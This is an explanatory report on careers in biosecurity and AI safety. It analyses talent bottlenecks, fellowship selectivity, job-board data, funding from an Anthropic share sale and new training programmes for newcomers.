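A pathogen that spread through soil, water and air could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more. People might then live on food made from bacteria fed with methane, or on algae grown in sealed tanks, but the factories would take a long time to build, and larger food reserves would give people that time.

A 25 per cent increase in food reserves may not help countries much. A country with four months of food would have five, and if farming stopped for a year it would still need seven months' worth from elsewhere. A country with one month of food would gain about a week. The target is therefore most useful where reserves are already large, or where industry could quickly switch to making food. One reader thought it would cost much less to prepare to scale up simple foods such as duckweed, seaweed and shellfish.

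The owner of this project needs to know how governments buy, store and rotate grain, and how to add to reserves without raising prices for people who are already hungry. An agricultural economist or a former food ministry official would already know some of this. Reserves would also help after a crop disease or a war, so the project has supporters who do not share the writer's worries about mirror bacteria.

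### Whether biology matters, and which work matters most

The Coefficient Giving writer argues that a lack of technical expertise or credentials rarely holds these projects back, and that commitment, judgement and initiative matter more. The table gives this some support, since biology is central to only two of the ten projects and useful in one other. The writer's team also hires on this principle. When it advertised for grantmakers in October 2025, Tessa and Anemone said applicants needed no background in biology.

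But the claim is about people who will lead projects and can recruit experts. It doesn't apply to SecureBio's metagenomics scientist or to most jobs in vaccine research, and the degree requirements in many advertisements show that employers often disagree with it. The ten projects also leave out much of the work that other experts favour. Seven of the twelve experts in Franz and Alexanian's collection recommended more work on detecting or monitoring pathogens, which is not on the list. The writer says some projects are missing because capable people already work on them, which may partly explain the omission.

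The experts also disagree about whether technical or policy work matters more. One who does technical work said that effective altruists focused on policy in 2018, turned to technology from 2020 to 2022, and then moved back towards policy, partly because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had left less money available. This expert thought a young person would probably find better mentors and career paths in policy, but doubted that governments would solve the problem without dedicated technical work. Another expert preferred public service and wanted the Pentagon to raise chemical and biological defence from less than 0.2 per cent of its budget to 1 per cent. That would require officials to argue for the money and spend it well.

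Each side partly depends on the other. Better respirators protect people only if governments or employers buy them, and a stockpile is of little use if the respirators fit badly. The disagreement is about which is scarcer now. The answer may have changed, since Franz and Alexanian conducted the interviews almost a year before they published them.

The dispute over natural and deliberate threats affects career choice because work that reduces one risk can increase another. One expert wants more monitoring of little-known viruses and more models that predict which could spread between people, arguing that decades of coronavirus research proved useful when COVID-19 appeared. This expert accepts that such models could be misused and would restrict access to them. Another warns that researchers who collect samples from wild animals often work without national safety rules and could carry a new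 virus into a city. Virus research is an obvious career for someone mainly worried about natural outbreaks, while someone more worried about accidents and weapons might prefer to regulate that research or join an intelligence service.

Work on respirators, clean air and sequencing to detect any pathogen is useful whichever side is right, so it is a reasonable choice for a newcomer with no firm view. An experienced intelligence analyst or vaccine developer has less reason to switch to it, because their existing skills probably matter more than the difference between the experts' rankings.

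## Why AI safety organisations lack people while rejecting most applicants

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records 2,203 applications and 126 offers for its summer 2026 fellowship. Yet MATS calls reducing the risks from powerful AI one of the world's most talent-constrained challenges. The field can be short of people while rejecting most applicants because those applicants may not be the kind of people it needs.

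### What a talent bottleneck is

A field has a talent bottleneck when a lack of people with particular skills limits its output more than a lack of money or ideas does. Shortages of money, posts and applicants are separate problems, and an organisation can have any of these problems without the others.

Suppose a research group has two senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors. It has money for twelve researchers and board approval for ten posts, and 500 people apply, of whom 40 could do good work under supervision. The group can still employ only eight people, the two seniors and six juniors. More money, posts or applicants would not change that. A third senior researcher could supervise three more juniors, which would bring the total to twelve, but the board's limit of ten posts would then be the bottleneck.

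This group rejects 494 of its 500 applicants, including 34 who could have done the work, and still truthfully says that it cannot find the people it needs.

Career advisers did not always distinguish a shortage of particular skills from a shortage of applicants. In the mid-2010s, 80,000 Hours began to argue that "talent gaps" held back work on many of the problems it cared about more than funding gaps did. Its 2017 and 2018 surveys, in which leaders put very high values on their recent hires, seemed to confirm this, and some readers concluded that jobs were waiting for them. 80,000 Hours published a clarification in 2018, explaining that organisations lacked particular skills and that a talent gap did not make their jobs easy to get. A few months later, an anonymous applicant described on the Effective Altruism Forum how hard it had been to get hired after a year of trying. These exchanges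 concerned effective altruism as a whole, but the same puzzle has since recurred in AI safety, with far more applicants.

### How a shortage of supervisors keeps juniors out

The fullest explanation comes from MATS Research's 23 interviews with employers and funders. Many talented juniors are entering the field, but a senior researcher can mentor only a few of them before the mentoring gets worse. An organisation that grows too fast can overwhelm its senior researchers, even when it has the money to hire.

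Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, mostly experienced researchers who can choose their own projects and contribute straight away. A bad hire would use up supervision that employers cannot spare, so they want strong evidence before making an offer. The best evidence is having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. According to MATS Research, this is far more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because professors usually praise their own students.

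To get these jobs, juniors need to have worked closely with a known researcher, but the jobs are where people get that experience. Those who never get one don't become senior enough to supervise others, so the shortage of supervisors continues.

The future supply of supervisors depends heavily on how many juniors employers take. As a simple illustration, assume that a junior needs five years to become a supervisor and that four in five stay in the field that long. If ten seniors supervise 20 juniors between them, an average of 3.2 juniors become supervisors each year, so the number of supervisors grows by 32 per cent a year before any seniors leave. With only five juniors, the growth is 8 per cent. Each employer may have good reason to leave training to others, since a junior it trains can leave for another employer, but the field stays short of supervisors if they all do this.

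Fellowships are meant to break this circle by letting a senior researcher watch a newcomer work for several months. But they take a lot of senior researchers' time. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Employers also told MATS Research that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Some wanted four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Others asked for a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering things like speed, communication and research taste (the ability to pick promising questions).

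Newcomers can do useful research when somebody supervises them. For example, participants in Anthropic's fellowship studied what happens when one AI model learns from data that another has generated. They had a model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Undesirable traits could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data, but only if both models started from the same base model. The field loses useful research like this when it has nobody to supervise more newcomers.

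The interview findings are summarised impressions, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also has an interest in the result, because it runs a fellowship and asks readers for donations. But it trains mostly juniors, so it had little reason to invent a finding that employers prefer seniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but it relies partly on the MATS interviews, so it is only partly independent evidence.

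### How selective the fellowships are

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to unpublished research that Zurek describes in the same review. MATS is somewhat less selective, and it took about a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first accepted open applications. Its published figures for summer 2026 show where people dropped out.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
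|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Had a work test or other serious consideration from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The last 63 people on the ranked lists went onto a waiting list. Mentors had looked at their work and thought them good enough to rank, so many of them probably missed out because there were too few places. These figures cannot show whether the 1,187 people cut between the first screening and the mentor stage were unsuitable or whether the programme just had to reduce their number.

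An acceptance rate also exaggerates how hard it is to get into at least one fellowship, because people apply to several. Someone who applied to ten programmes with a 3 per cent chance at each would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer if the results were independent. They are not independent, because the programmes look for similar things, so a strong applicant might get several offers and a weak one none.

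Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes an unsuccessful application to MATS that took about 22 hours, including four on the general application, 13 on questions for particular mentors and three on a work test. If all 2,203 applicants the following summer had spent four hours each, the total would have been about 8,800 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Applicants can reuse some of this work, since other fellowships ask similar questions.

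### Where could 2,000 fellows go?

Despite this selectivity, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in the field. If the same share of the 2026 fellows did so, the field would need positions for 1,600 to 2,000 people in a single year.

McAleese's figures imply far less room than that. A technical field of 620 full-time equivalents that grows by 21 per cent adds about 130 posts a year. At three cohorts a year, MATS would have about 360 fellows, and 80 per cent of them, or 288, could more than fill those posts on their own. The following table uses more generous assumptions about the size and growth of the field, and ends with the highest estimate for 2026.

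| Who is in the count | People | Growth per year | New posts per year | Fellows per new post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, 2025 | 620 | 21% | 130 | 15 to 19 |
| All staff, 2025 | 1,110 | 40% | 444 | 4.5 to 5.6 |
| Narrow definition, high estimate for 2026 | 2,000 | 40% | 800 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| Broad definition, high estimate for 2026 | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 1 to 1.3 |

An undercount of the field could therefore explain much of the gap, but only the last row has enough openings for 80 per cent of the fellows. That row assumes both the largest headcount and the fastest growth, and many of the people it counts are academics or company security staff who would probably not have come through a fellowship. Departures also create vacancies, but if one in ten technical staff left each year, the first row would still have only about 190 openings, which is far too few.

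Another possibility is that the same people do several fellowships. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent had done at least one other. Including earlier and later fellowships, they averaged roughly 1.2 each, so 2,000 to 2,500 completions might represent about 1,600 to 2,000 different people. This reduces the gap by about a fifth. Fellows may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, in which case the overlap is larger.

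The 80 per cent figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Clay got a similar number across the nine fellowships but describes it as only a rough indication. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye who was working in AI safety, without a formal definition. Some of the LinkedIn profiles belonged to current fellows, and people who had left the field may have been less likely to mention a fellowship. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high, and one asked how many alumni had gone to the companies building the most advanced AI. Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5 per cent, worked there outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety.

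"Working in AI safety" also covers former fellows who have not filled a new post at an organisation. They may be doing a doctorate, living on a grant, starting an organisation or doing another fellowship. Ten per cent of MATS's earlier alumni started an organisation. About 20 per cent of the alumni of ERA, one of the nine programmes, did another fellowship, compared with 7 per cent of MATS's. Some fellows may need two fellowships to change careers, so the second is not necessarily wasted, but they still have to find an employer afterwards.

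MATS's record also comes from a time when far fewer fellows were competing for jobs, and Zurek suspects that short or remote programmes place fewer people than MATS does. McAleese probably missed a good part of the field, but many of the people finishing in 2026 will probably still not find a job in it within a year. The 80 per cent figure may therefore overstate the chance that a fellowship leads to a job.

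### Is money or people the limit now?

Much more money may soon be available. Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* The company went public on 19 November. It was valued at $1.5 trillion at the offering, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price.

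UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays a TechCrunch estimate of how much might come from the company's own fund and its staff. The $156 billion consists of about $80 billion in the fund, $23 billion in staff pledges, and $53 billion from the company to match those pledges. The founders' full pledges must be additional, because they are larger than the staff and matching amounts combined. The estimate assumes a share price of about $95. It would be about $136 billion at the offering price of $83, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares had fallen below the offering price by the following Tuesday.

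Little of this money can reach AI safety organisations immediately. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders can revoke their pledges. Donors can also put shares into funds that pay out to charities years later. Not all of the money will go to AI safety. The company's fund is for spreading the benefits of AI, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Staff choose their own causes, and people close to effective altruism often support causes such as global health and animal welfare.

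If 1 per cent of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matching went to AI safety each year, it would add $760 million to the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving forecast for 2026. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for about 2,500 people, more than the whole field under the narrow definition. It would be hard to find supervisors for them. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic money is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

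Money can ease some of the shortage, however. Higher pay might persuade a senior engineer to leave an ordinary software company, and a grant can pay a researcher to mentor others. The share sale may also make some experienced AI company staff rich enough to work wherever they like. If a few dozen of them chose to supervise newcomers at non-profits, that could help more than their donations.

Some organisations are still short of money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and notes that it doesn't fund some types of project because of how it has to position itself. A good project of one of these types may have willing staff but no money to pay them. The organisations that Coefficient Giving does support are more likely to be limited by a lack of experienced people, so another large donor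 would help them less than it would help the projects Coefficient Giving doesn't fund.

### What automation does to the shortage

Some teams at the leading AI companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began building whole features by themselves. Employers therefore expect to want fewer juniors and more people with good judgment.

Automating experiments with AI agents could ease the shortage of supervisors in the short run. A senior researcher who used to need three juniors to run experiments might get the same work from AI agents, in less time than it took to manage the juniors. John Teichman, who carried out the MATS interviews, wrote in reply to a reader that most organisations had been built around one person's new research agenda, which everyone else worked on. With automated experiments, he said, several new agendas might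 move forward quickly at the same time.

But juniors have traditionally learned judgment by running experiments. If employers give that work to AI systems, fewer people will become the seniors those employers say they will want. In the earlier calculation, reducing the number of juniors for every ten seniors from 20 to five slowed the growth in supervisors from 32 to 8 per cent a year. The slowdown would be the same whether employers lacked the time to train juniors or no longer needed them.

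How much this matters depends on how long the field will need human judgment. If, within five years, AI systems can choose good research questions and check the answers, training new supervisors will have been partly wasted effort. If they learn to do the experiments but not to judge them, the field will be short of people who can, because it stopped training them. For somebody starting out, a position with some say over what to study is safer than one that consists mostly of running other people's code.

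### Do organisations recruit badly?

Critics of hiring in AI safety think that enough capable people are applying, or would apply, and that the shortage exists because organisations fail to recognise them.

One complaint is that organisations look for people in too few places. Readers of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few open to applicants elsewhere are for technical people. Experienced professionals who have tried to move into AI safety complain that interviewers test whether they know the community's vocabulary and have attended its events more than whether they can do the job. Some advertisements they saw combined several jobs in one, or used titles that a specialist from another industry would never search for. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a post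 managing a small team.

The scoring system MATS used in summer 2026 shows how such a preference can work in practice. For its largest track, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical ability 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen projects, by 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 80 on everything would therefore get a total of 80 with directly relevant experience, but 64 with distant experience. Only about the top 600 advanced to the next stage, so a capable applicant from a distant field could easily be rejected.

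Selection errors are also common when many people compete for few places. Zurek notes that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later performance. If the correlation is 0.5 and both scores and performance are normally distributed, a programme that takes the top 5.7 per cent by score will find only about a quarter of the top 5.7 per cent by performance. At MATS, that would be roughly 30 of the best 126. Those it chose would still be well above the average applicant, so the programme could look successful while missing most of the best candidates.

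Employers can reasonably defend some of this. Relevant experience may well predict who can work without much help, which matters when supervision is scarce. Learning how the field works can take much longer than outsiders expect, particularly for jobs that involve strategy. Some employers have seen people with impressive careers elsewhere do badly in work trials. Employers also learn less from written applications now that anyone can produce a polished one with an AI model, which gives them another reason to trust people they know.

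These answers are most convincing for research jobs, where a weak hire takes up a lot of a senior colleague's time. They are less convincing for an experienced head of finance or operations, who may need some explanation of the field but can manage other people from the start. If organisations mainly lack experienced managers, rejecting them out of caution because they are new to the field prolongs the shortage.

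Unfilled places are probably the best evidence for the critics. Zurek reports that many fellowships, including at least a few policy programmes, accept fewer people than they have room for. A lack of supervisors cannot explain an empty place if a mentor is available for it. Either the applicants fall below the standard, or the programmes set the standard too high or measure it badly. MATS's waiting list is evidence against the critics, since 63 people had satisfied at least one mentor and still got no offer. The supervision shortage and poor selection could both be real, and their relative importance probably differs between programmes.

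A programme with spare places could test this by admitting some applicants just below its usual cut-off and comparing their later work with that of the other fellows. If the two groups did about equally well, the cut-off would be too high. Programmes could also share more of what they learn about applicants. Zurek suggests letting someone who narrowly missed a place at one fellowship go straight to an interview at another. A comment on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes joint recruitment, since organisations often run full hiring rounds for almost the same skills. This would save applicants a lot of time, but if the shared assessment misjudged a good candidate, they would lose their chance at every organisation at once.

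## The shortage of people in biosecurity and the difficulty of getting in

In biosecurity, as in AI safety, funders say they cannot find enough of the right people, even though newcomers say they cannot get jobs. The problem is on a smaller scale in biosecurity, and less training is available.

Renaissance Philanthropy, which trains scientists to design research programmes that donors might fund, wrote in August 2026 that hundreds of millions of dollars, and plausibly billions, would go into biosecurity over the coming years. It expected that the bottleneck would soon be a shortage of people with credible plans for spending the money. Coefficient Giving noted in its spring call for proposals that people with exciting ideas are often too slow to ask for funding, even though a first application takes at most 500 words. In July 2026 an organiser at the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing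 in a personal capacity, argued that the field's main constraint was a lack of people, and that anyone with drive and a record of finishing things could help, whatever their background.

A newcomer who discovered biosecurity in 2023 and looked for work mainly in the United States reported that introductory courses and short research projects were easy to find, but full-time posts were not. Employers were excited about former congressional staff, recent microbiology PhDs and ex-Google engineers, because a small organisation with urgent work gains more by hiring someone like that than by training a 22-year-old. The newcomer objected less to this preference than to being told that another degree was a waste of time, when the field's leaders had such degrees and its programmes asked for them.

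The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* accepts people who have a master's degree or a doctorate, are studying for a doctorate, or have at least three years' relevant experience, so someone who has just finished a first degree cannot apply.

### What the job board shows

Someone who works on the 80,000 Hours job board replied to the newcomer with a count of the biosecurity jobs it had listed in 2025.

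| Experience the employer wanted | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | 32 | 11% |
| Entry level or 1 to 4 years | 12 | 4% |
| 1 to 4 years | 69 | 24% |
| 1 to 9 years | 31 | 11% |
| 5 to 9 years | 73 | 25% |
| 5 years or more | 20 | 7% |
| 10 years or more | 40 | 14% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |

Of the 287 posts, 144 were open to people with less than five years' experience, and 44 of those were open to beginners. On this count, biosecurity employers do not advertise almost entirely for experienced people. There is also no sign that they ask for more experience than AI safety employers do. In the June 2026 snapshot of eight AI safety organisations, only 6 per cent of posts were explicitly early-career, though that count used a different method.

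The newcomer answered that many of the junior posts were also open to senior candidates or required a master's degree or a doctorate. Others were part-time trials or forms for registering interest. It would be hard to find more than five to ten posts on the board's current entry-level list that a young person without a PhD had a realistic chance of getting.

That estimate fits the annual count. If each of the 44 posts stayed on the board for six to twelve weeks, about five to ten would be open at any time. A beginner who needs a job this month has to choose from those, and some will be in the wrong country.

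Another reader suggested checking who got the jobs, since a popular job advertised as needing two years' experience may go to someone with eight. The count does not show who was hired, only what employers asked for. It also comes from a single job board, whose staff admit that they miss some openings and that their own values affect which ones they list.

Only about 160 people work full-time on extreme biological risks, so most of the 287 posts were probably in the wider field, at universities, health agencies and vaccine developers. A beginner may have a fair chance of finding work on pandemics in general but almost no chance of joining one of the small non-profits that the advice is usually about.

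The same board listed about 1,200 AI safety and security posts a year in the three years to March 2026, roughly four times as many as in biosecurity. Estimates of the number of specialists in AI risk range from three to thirteen times the 160 in extreme biological risk. By this rough comparison, biosecurity has few openings mainly because the field is small.

An engineering student reported much worse odds on LinkedIn, where every biosecurity listing they looked at had more than 300 applicants. The student guessed that at least 50 qualified people were competing for each job, but had no data on this and wondered whether they were looking at the wrong listings. As with fellowships, the same people may also be applying for many of the jobs. If each person applied for 20, then 300 applications per job would amount to only 15 people per job.

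### Too few founders, too few junior posts

Both accounts can be right, because the people funders want are mostly not the people looking for junior jobs. The ten projects on Coefficient Giving's list need people who can lead them, and recent graduates who need supervision cannot do that, however many apply.

But a shortage of leaders also causes a shortage of junior posts, because organisations can't hire until someone founds them. If new leaders took on all ten projects and each built an organisation of nine people (about the average for the field's specialist groups), three of them junior, that would create 30 junior posts. This would be a large addition to the 44 that the job board listed for beginners in 2025.

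The existing groups are often too small to train beginners, for the same reasons that apply to supervisors in AI safety. A SecureBio employee said the organisation had hired mostly senior people, although it was then looking for a bioinformatics engineer with two years' experience and no advanced degree. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recently added an associate director, a senior adviser and a senior policy manager to its biosecurity unit. The vacancies it lists include a chief operating officer and a senior programme officer at Sentinel Bio. Those that sound most junior are administrative, such as an operations coordinator at the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, so a beginner willing to do administration may get in sooner than one who insists on research.

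Growth does seem to bring in staff who are less senior. Tessa and Anemone report that the research group Active Site added eight members in the first half of 2026, at least three of them associate scientists.

A lack of money probably isn't limiting the number of junior posts. Coefficient Giving made over $150 million in biosecurity grants in part of 2026, or more than $900,000 for each of the 160 specialists, though much of that pays for equipment and research. In spring, the team had expected to give more than $100 million in the whole year. This slightly complicates the funders' account of a lack of project leaders, since the team has evidently still found a good deal to fund.

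*Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, for people from the armed forces, government, universities and companies. It reports another gap, a "near absence of human capital" where the public and private sectors meet. Companies make most of the tools for detecting outbreaks, for example, but officials often don't know what to do with the data or whose job it is to act on it. Someone who could connect the two sectors would need to have worked in at least one of them, so this gap creates few openings for beginners either.

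### Why AI safety is easier to start in

Most AI safety applicants are rejected too, but beginners have more ways to try the field. Universities around the United States have AI safety student groups, and Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. In biosecurity, the lack of fellowships kept coming up as a gap, according to Braithwaite, a former doctor who co-founded the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a British group that helps people enter the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had more than 2,000 AI safety graduates at the time of its old advertisement *Biosecurity Specialist*, while its biosecurity pilot in late 2023 had a little over 100 participants.

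Secrecy makes it harder for newcomers to prove themselves. In AI safety, a student can test a freely available model at home and publish the results. A biosecurity student who found a new way around DNA screening shouldn't publish it, so an employer may never see the student's best work. The Coefficient Giving writer now thinks the field has been too cautious about sharing information, partly because open AI models may give attackers the most dangerous information anyway. The writer still discourages people from idly thinking up ways to kill everyone with pathogens.

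Personal trust matters more when people cannot discuss their work openly. Braithwaite credits her change of career to an invitation-only group that meets every Monday in Cambridge, which she joined when she had only just heard of biosecurity. The group seems to have worked well for her and several others, but people who live far from Cambridge cannot attend.

Government jobs make up much of the wider field, and they depend on politics. Buchanan and colleagues describe how the White House's interest in leading on biosecurity has repeatedly risen and fallen over nearly 30 years and six administrations. After the recent cuts at US health agencies, a student's chance of getting a federal post after five years of training depends on who is in office by then. Some employers in AI safety are unreliable too, but the largest are companies that pay their safety staff from their own money.

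Biosecurity also depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving pays for Renaissance Philanthropy's training programme, has made a grant for a new fellowship in London, and agreed to fund the Cambridge hub's first full-time post. Under its old name, it also supported the Johns Hopkins fellowship. It provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety too, but people in that field can at least apply to AI companies.

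Larger food reserves are among the ten projects that a Coefficient Giving staff member wants somebody to take on. But the funder's call for proposals lists food stockpiling among the areas outside its main priorities, where it expects applications to be less likely to succeed. A founder considering that project should ask about funding before leaving a job.

### New ways in

Several programmes for newcomers started in 2026, after the newcomer's complaint, and they have lower entry requirements than the older ones.

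The cheapest first step is BlueDot's biosecurity course, a 30-hour programme according to *Biosecurity course*, a listing on the Effective Altruism website. BlueDot Impact's *Building a Pandemic-Proof World* sets out the syllabus, which includes optional lessons on basic biology and ends with a unit on how to contribute. BlueDot also gives grants to individuals. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants must show what the money would change, but not that a career move would be impossible without it. Previous work on biosecurity or AI safety is the most useful evidence, but BlueDot will consider strong work in another area. It also offers smaller grants of up to $20,000 for a project or a period of exploration, which can cover living costs.

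Pivotal (2026), until then best known for AI safety fellowships, held its first Frontier Biodefense Fellowship in London from August to October. It planned for at least 20 fellows, each with a mentor, and offered £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks, plus support with travel and accommodation. Anyone over 18 could apply, including undergraduates and people who knew no biology. The projects ranged from respirators and clean air to policy on mirror bacteria.

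The Cambridge hub helped start another fellowship with ERA, which also began in AI safety. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes eight weeks of full-time, funded research on biological risks that AI makes worse. ERA has no degree requirement, but thinks the fellowship is especially valuable for PhD students, early-career researchers and professionals from neighbouring fields.

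Other programmes recruit people with more experience, or from outside the usual countries. Brown University's Pandemic Center trains African professionals in biosecurity policy. According to Daily Maverick's *Beyond infrastructure*, an article by the programme's staff, a Carnegie Corporation grant pays for more than 30 people a year, five to seven of whom get year-long placements. A Carnegie director quoted in the article gives a figure of up to 30 leaders over three years, so the two figures may cover different parts of the programme. The 2026 group has 36 people from more than 15 countries, including lawyers, vets and engineers. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement* describes the placements as a fellowship for mid-career professionals.

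A single placement could make a noticeable difference at the tiny support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, one of the possible hosts.

| Programme | Run by | Length | Places | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Biodefense Fellowship | Pivotal | 9 weeks | At least 20 | Anyone over 18 |
| AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship | ERA | 8 weeks | Not published | Anyone over 18 |
| African biosecurity placements | Brown University Pandemic Center | 1 year | 5 to 7 a year | Mid-career professionals in Africa |
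| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Part-time for a year | 25 in 2026 | People with a graduate degree, doctoral students, or 3 years' experience |
| Big if True Science Accelerator | Renaissance Philanthropy | About 4 months | 10 to 14 | Scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs |

The accelerator is the closest match to what funders say they lack. Its fellows design a large research programme and present it to donors and government agencies at the end. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Big if True Science Accelerator (BiTS)* says that applicants don't generally need a background in biology, though progress in some areas would be hard without one. A single group of 10 to 14 fellows could in principle supply a leader for every project on Coefficient Giving's list, if their ideas matched it.

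AI safety programmes run much of the new biosecurity training. MATS now has a biosecurity stream, and its *SecureBio AI* lists engineering experience with language models and knowledge of biosecurity as qualifications for people who want to test models or safeguards. Relying on these programmes has let the field grow quickly, but it favours work that combines AI and biology. Most of the ten projects need other expertise, such as procurement, mechanical engineering or farm policy, and of the new fellowships only Pivotal's seems to train many people for them.

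Mentors could run short. Pivotal lists 17 mentors for its first group, equal to about a tenth of the field's specialists, and its organisers are unsure whether they can find enough for large groups in future.

### Does training lead to a job?

Competition for fellowships shows that many people want to work in biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins fellowship took 25 of more than 270 applicants, or 9 per cent, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025). UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, had more than 2,400 applications for 20 places on its 2025 youth fellowship, a three-month programme for early-career scientists from the Global South. Its acceptance rate of less than 1 per cent makes it far more selective than MATS.

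Data on what people do after training is much harder to find. Braithwaite says that about two months after the first ERA biosecurity fellowship ended, around half of the fellows already had biosecurity jobs. This is encouraging, but she helped to organise the fellowship, doesn't give the number of fellows, and doesn't separate those who found a job from those who had one before. MATS's figure of 80 per cent is for earlier alumni, who have had much longer to look, so the comparison doesn't show that AI safety fellowships work better. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* highlights former fellows who work on risks from AI.

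The Johns Hopkins fellowship mostly takes people who already have jobs, so a beginner can learn little from it about getting a first one. Its 2026 fellows came from employers such as the World Health Organization, the European Commission and the UK Home Office. The programme has more than 330 alumni, about twice the number of full-time specialists in extreme biological risk, so many of them must work in the wider field or only part-time on biosecurity.

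Renaissance Philanthropy reports that people from earlier rounds of its accelerator, which were not all about biosecurity, now run €40 million research challenges or have started companies and non-profits. These cases are impressive, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of people who tried and failed. A staff member at ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, said that four of its former volunteers had moved into paid biosecurity work. This suggests that volunteering can lead to a job for people who can afford to work unpaid.

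The new fellowships may soon train more people than the specialist groups can hire. If five programmes each took 20 people once or twice a year, they would produce 100 to 200 fellows a year. The specialist field would add only 80 posts even if it grew by half in a year. The wider field could hire many of the rest, as could any new organisations.

### Specialise first or start now?

The newcomer wanted the field to tell young people plainly that good jobs may take five to ten years of preparation, such as a PhD, several years in Congress or a career in engineering. The organiser at the Centre for Effective Altruism, who had a different reader in mind, wanted people to begin right away.

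Someone with ten years in logistics, public procurement or manufacturing would gain little from more study. They already have the skills the respirator project needs, and can learn enough biology as they work or hire someone who knows it. The main risk for them is giving up a salary for a grant that may not be renewed. With a small grant, or a project alongside their current job, they could find out whether funders are interested before they resign.

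The same advice is much weaker for a 21-year-old with no work record. The organiser suggests that students start a campus group, hold events, write for the college paper and persuade older professionals to change careers. This is useful practice for operations or field-building, and a mid-career recruit might well lead one of the missing projects. But if students mainly recruit other students, more people will be waiting for jobs that don't exist yet.

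Specialising is clearly right for laboratory science, and usually right for government posts that ask for a graduate degree or several years' experience. Today's leaders have doctorates and law degrees, but this is weaker evidence for specialising than the newcomer suggests, because many of them trained before there was any other way into the field. Specialising is also slow. A graduate who began a five-year PhD in 2027 would finish in 2032, after the target dates of all ten projects. Pivotal's organisers expect the most dangerous period to fall in the next 3 to 15 years, so the graduate might finish just in time or rather late.

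Starting a project can also be slow. Braithwaite and a colleague founded the Cambridge hub in November 2023, when she had just left medicine for an operations job. They ran a reading group, a series of talks and a conference for about 100 people before she became the hub's first full-time employee two years later. She created her own post, as the advice recommends, but she already had a profession and a salary when she began.

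Most undergraduates can test their interest before committing to either route, because some of the work is cheap and safe to do at home. One reader of the ten-project list noted that a usable particle counter costs about $70 and, even uncalibrated, can measure how fast a home-made filter clears smoke from a room. A student who did that carefully and wrote it up would have something to show Pivotal or an employer, and would find out whether they liked the work. If they then choose longer training, a subject with jobs outside biosecurity, such as epidemiology, mechanical engineering or public administration, is safer while the field depends so much on one funder and on elections.
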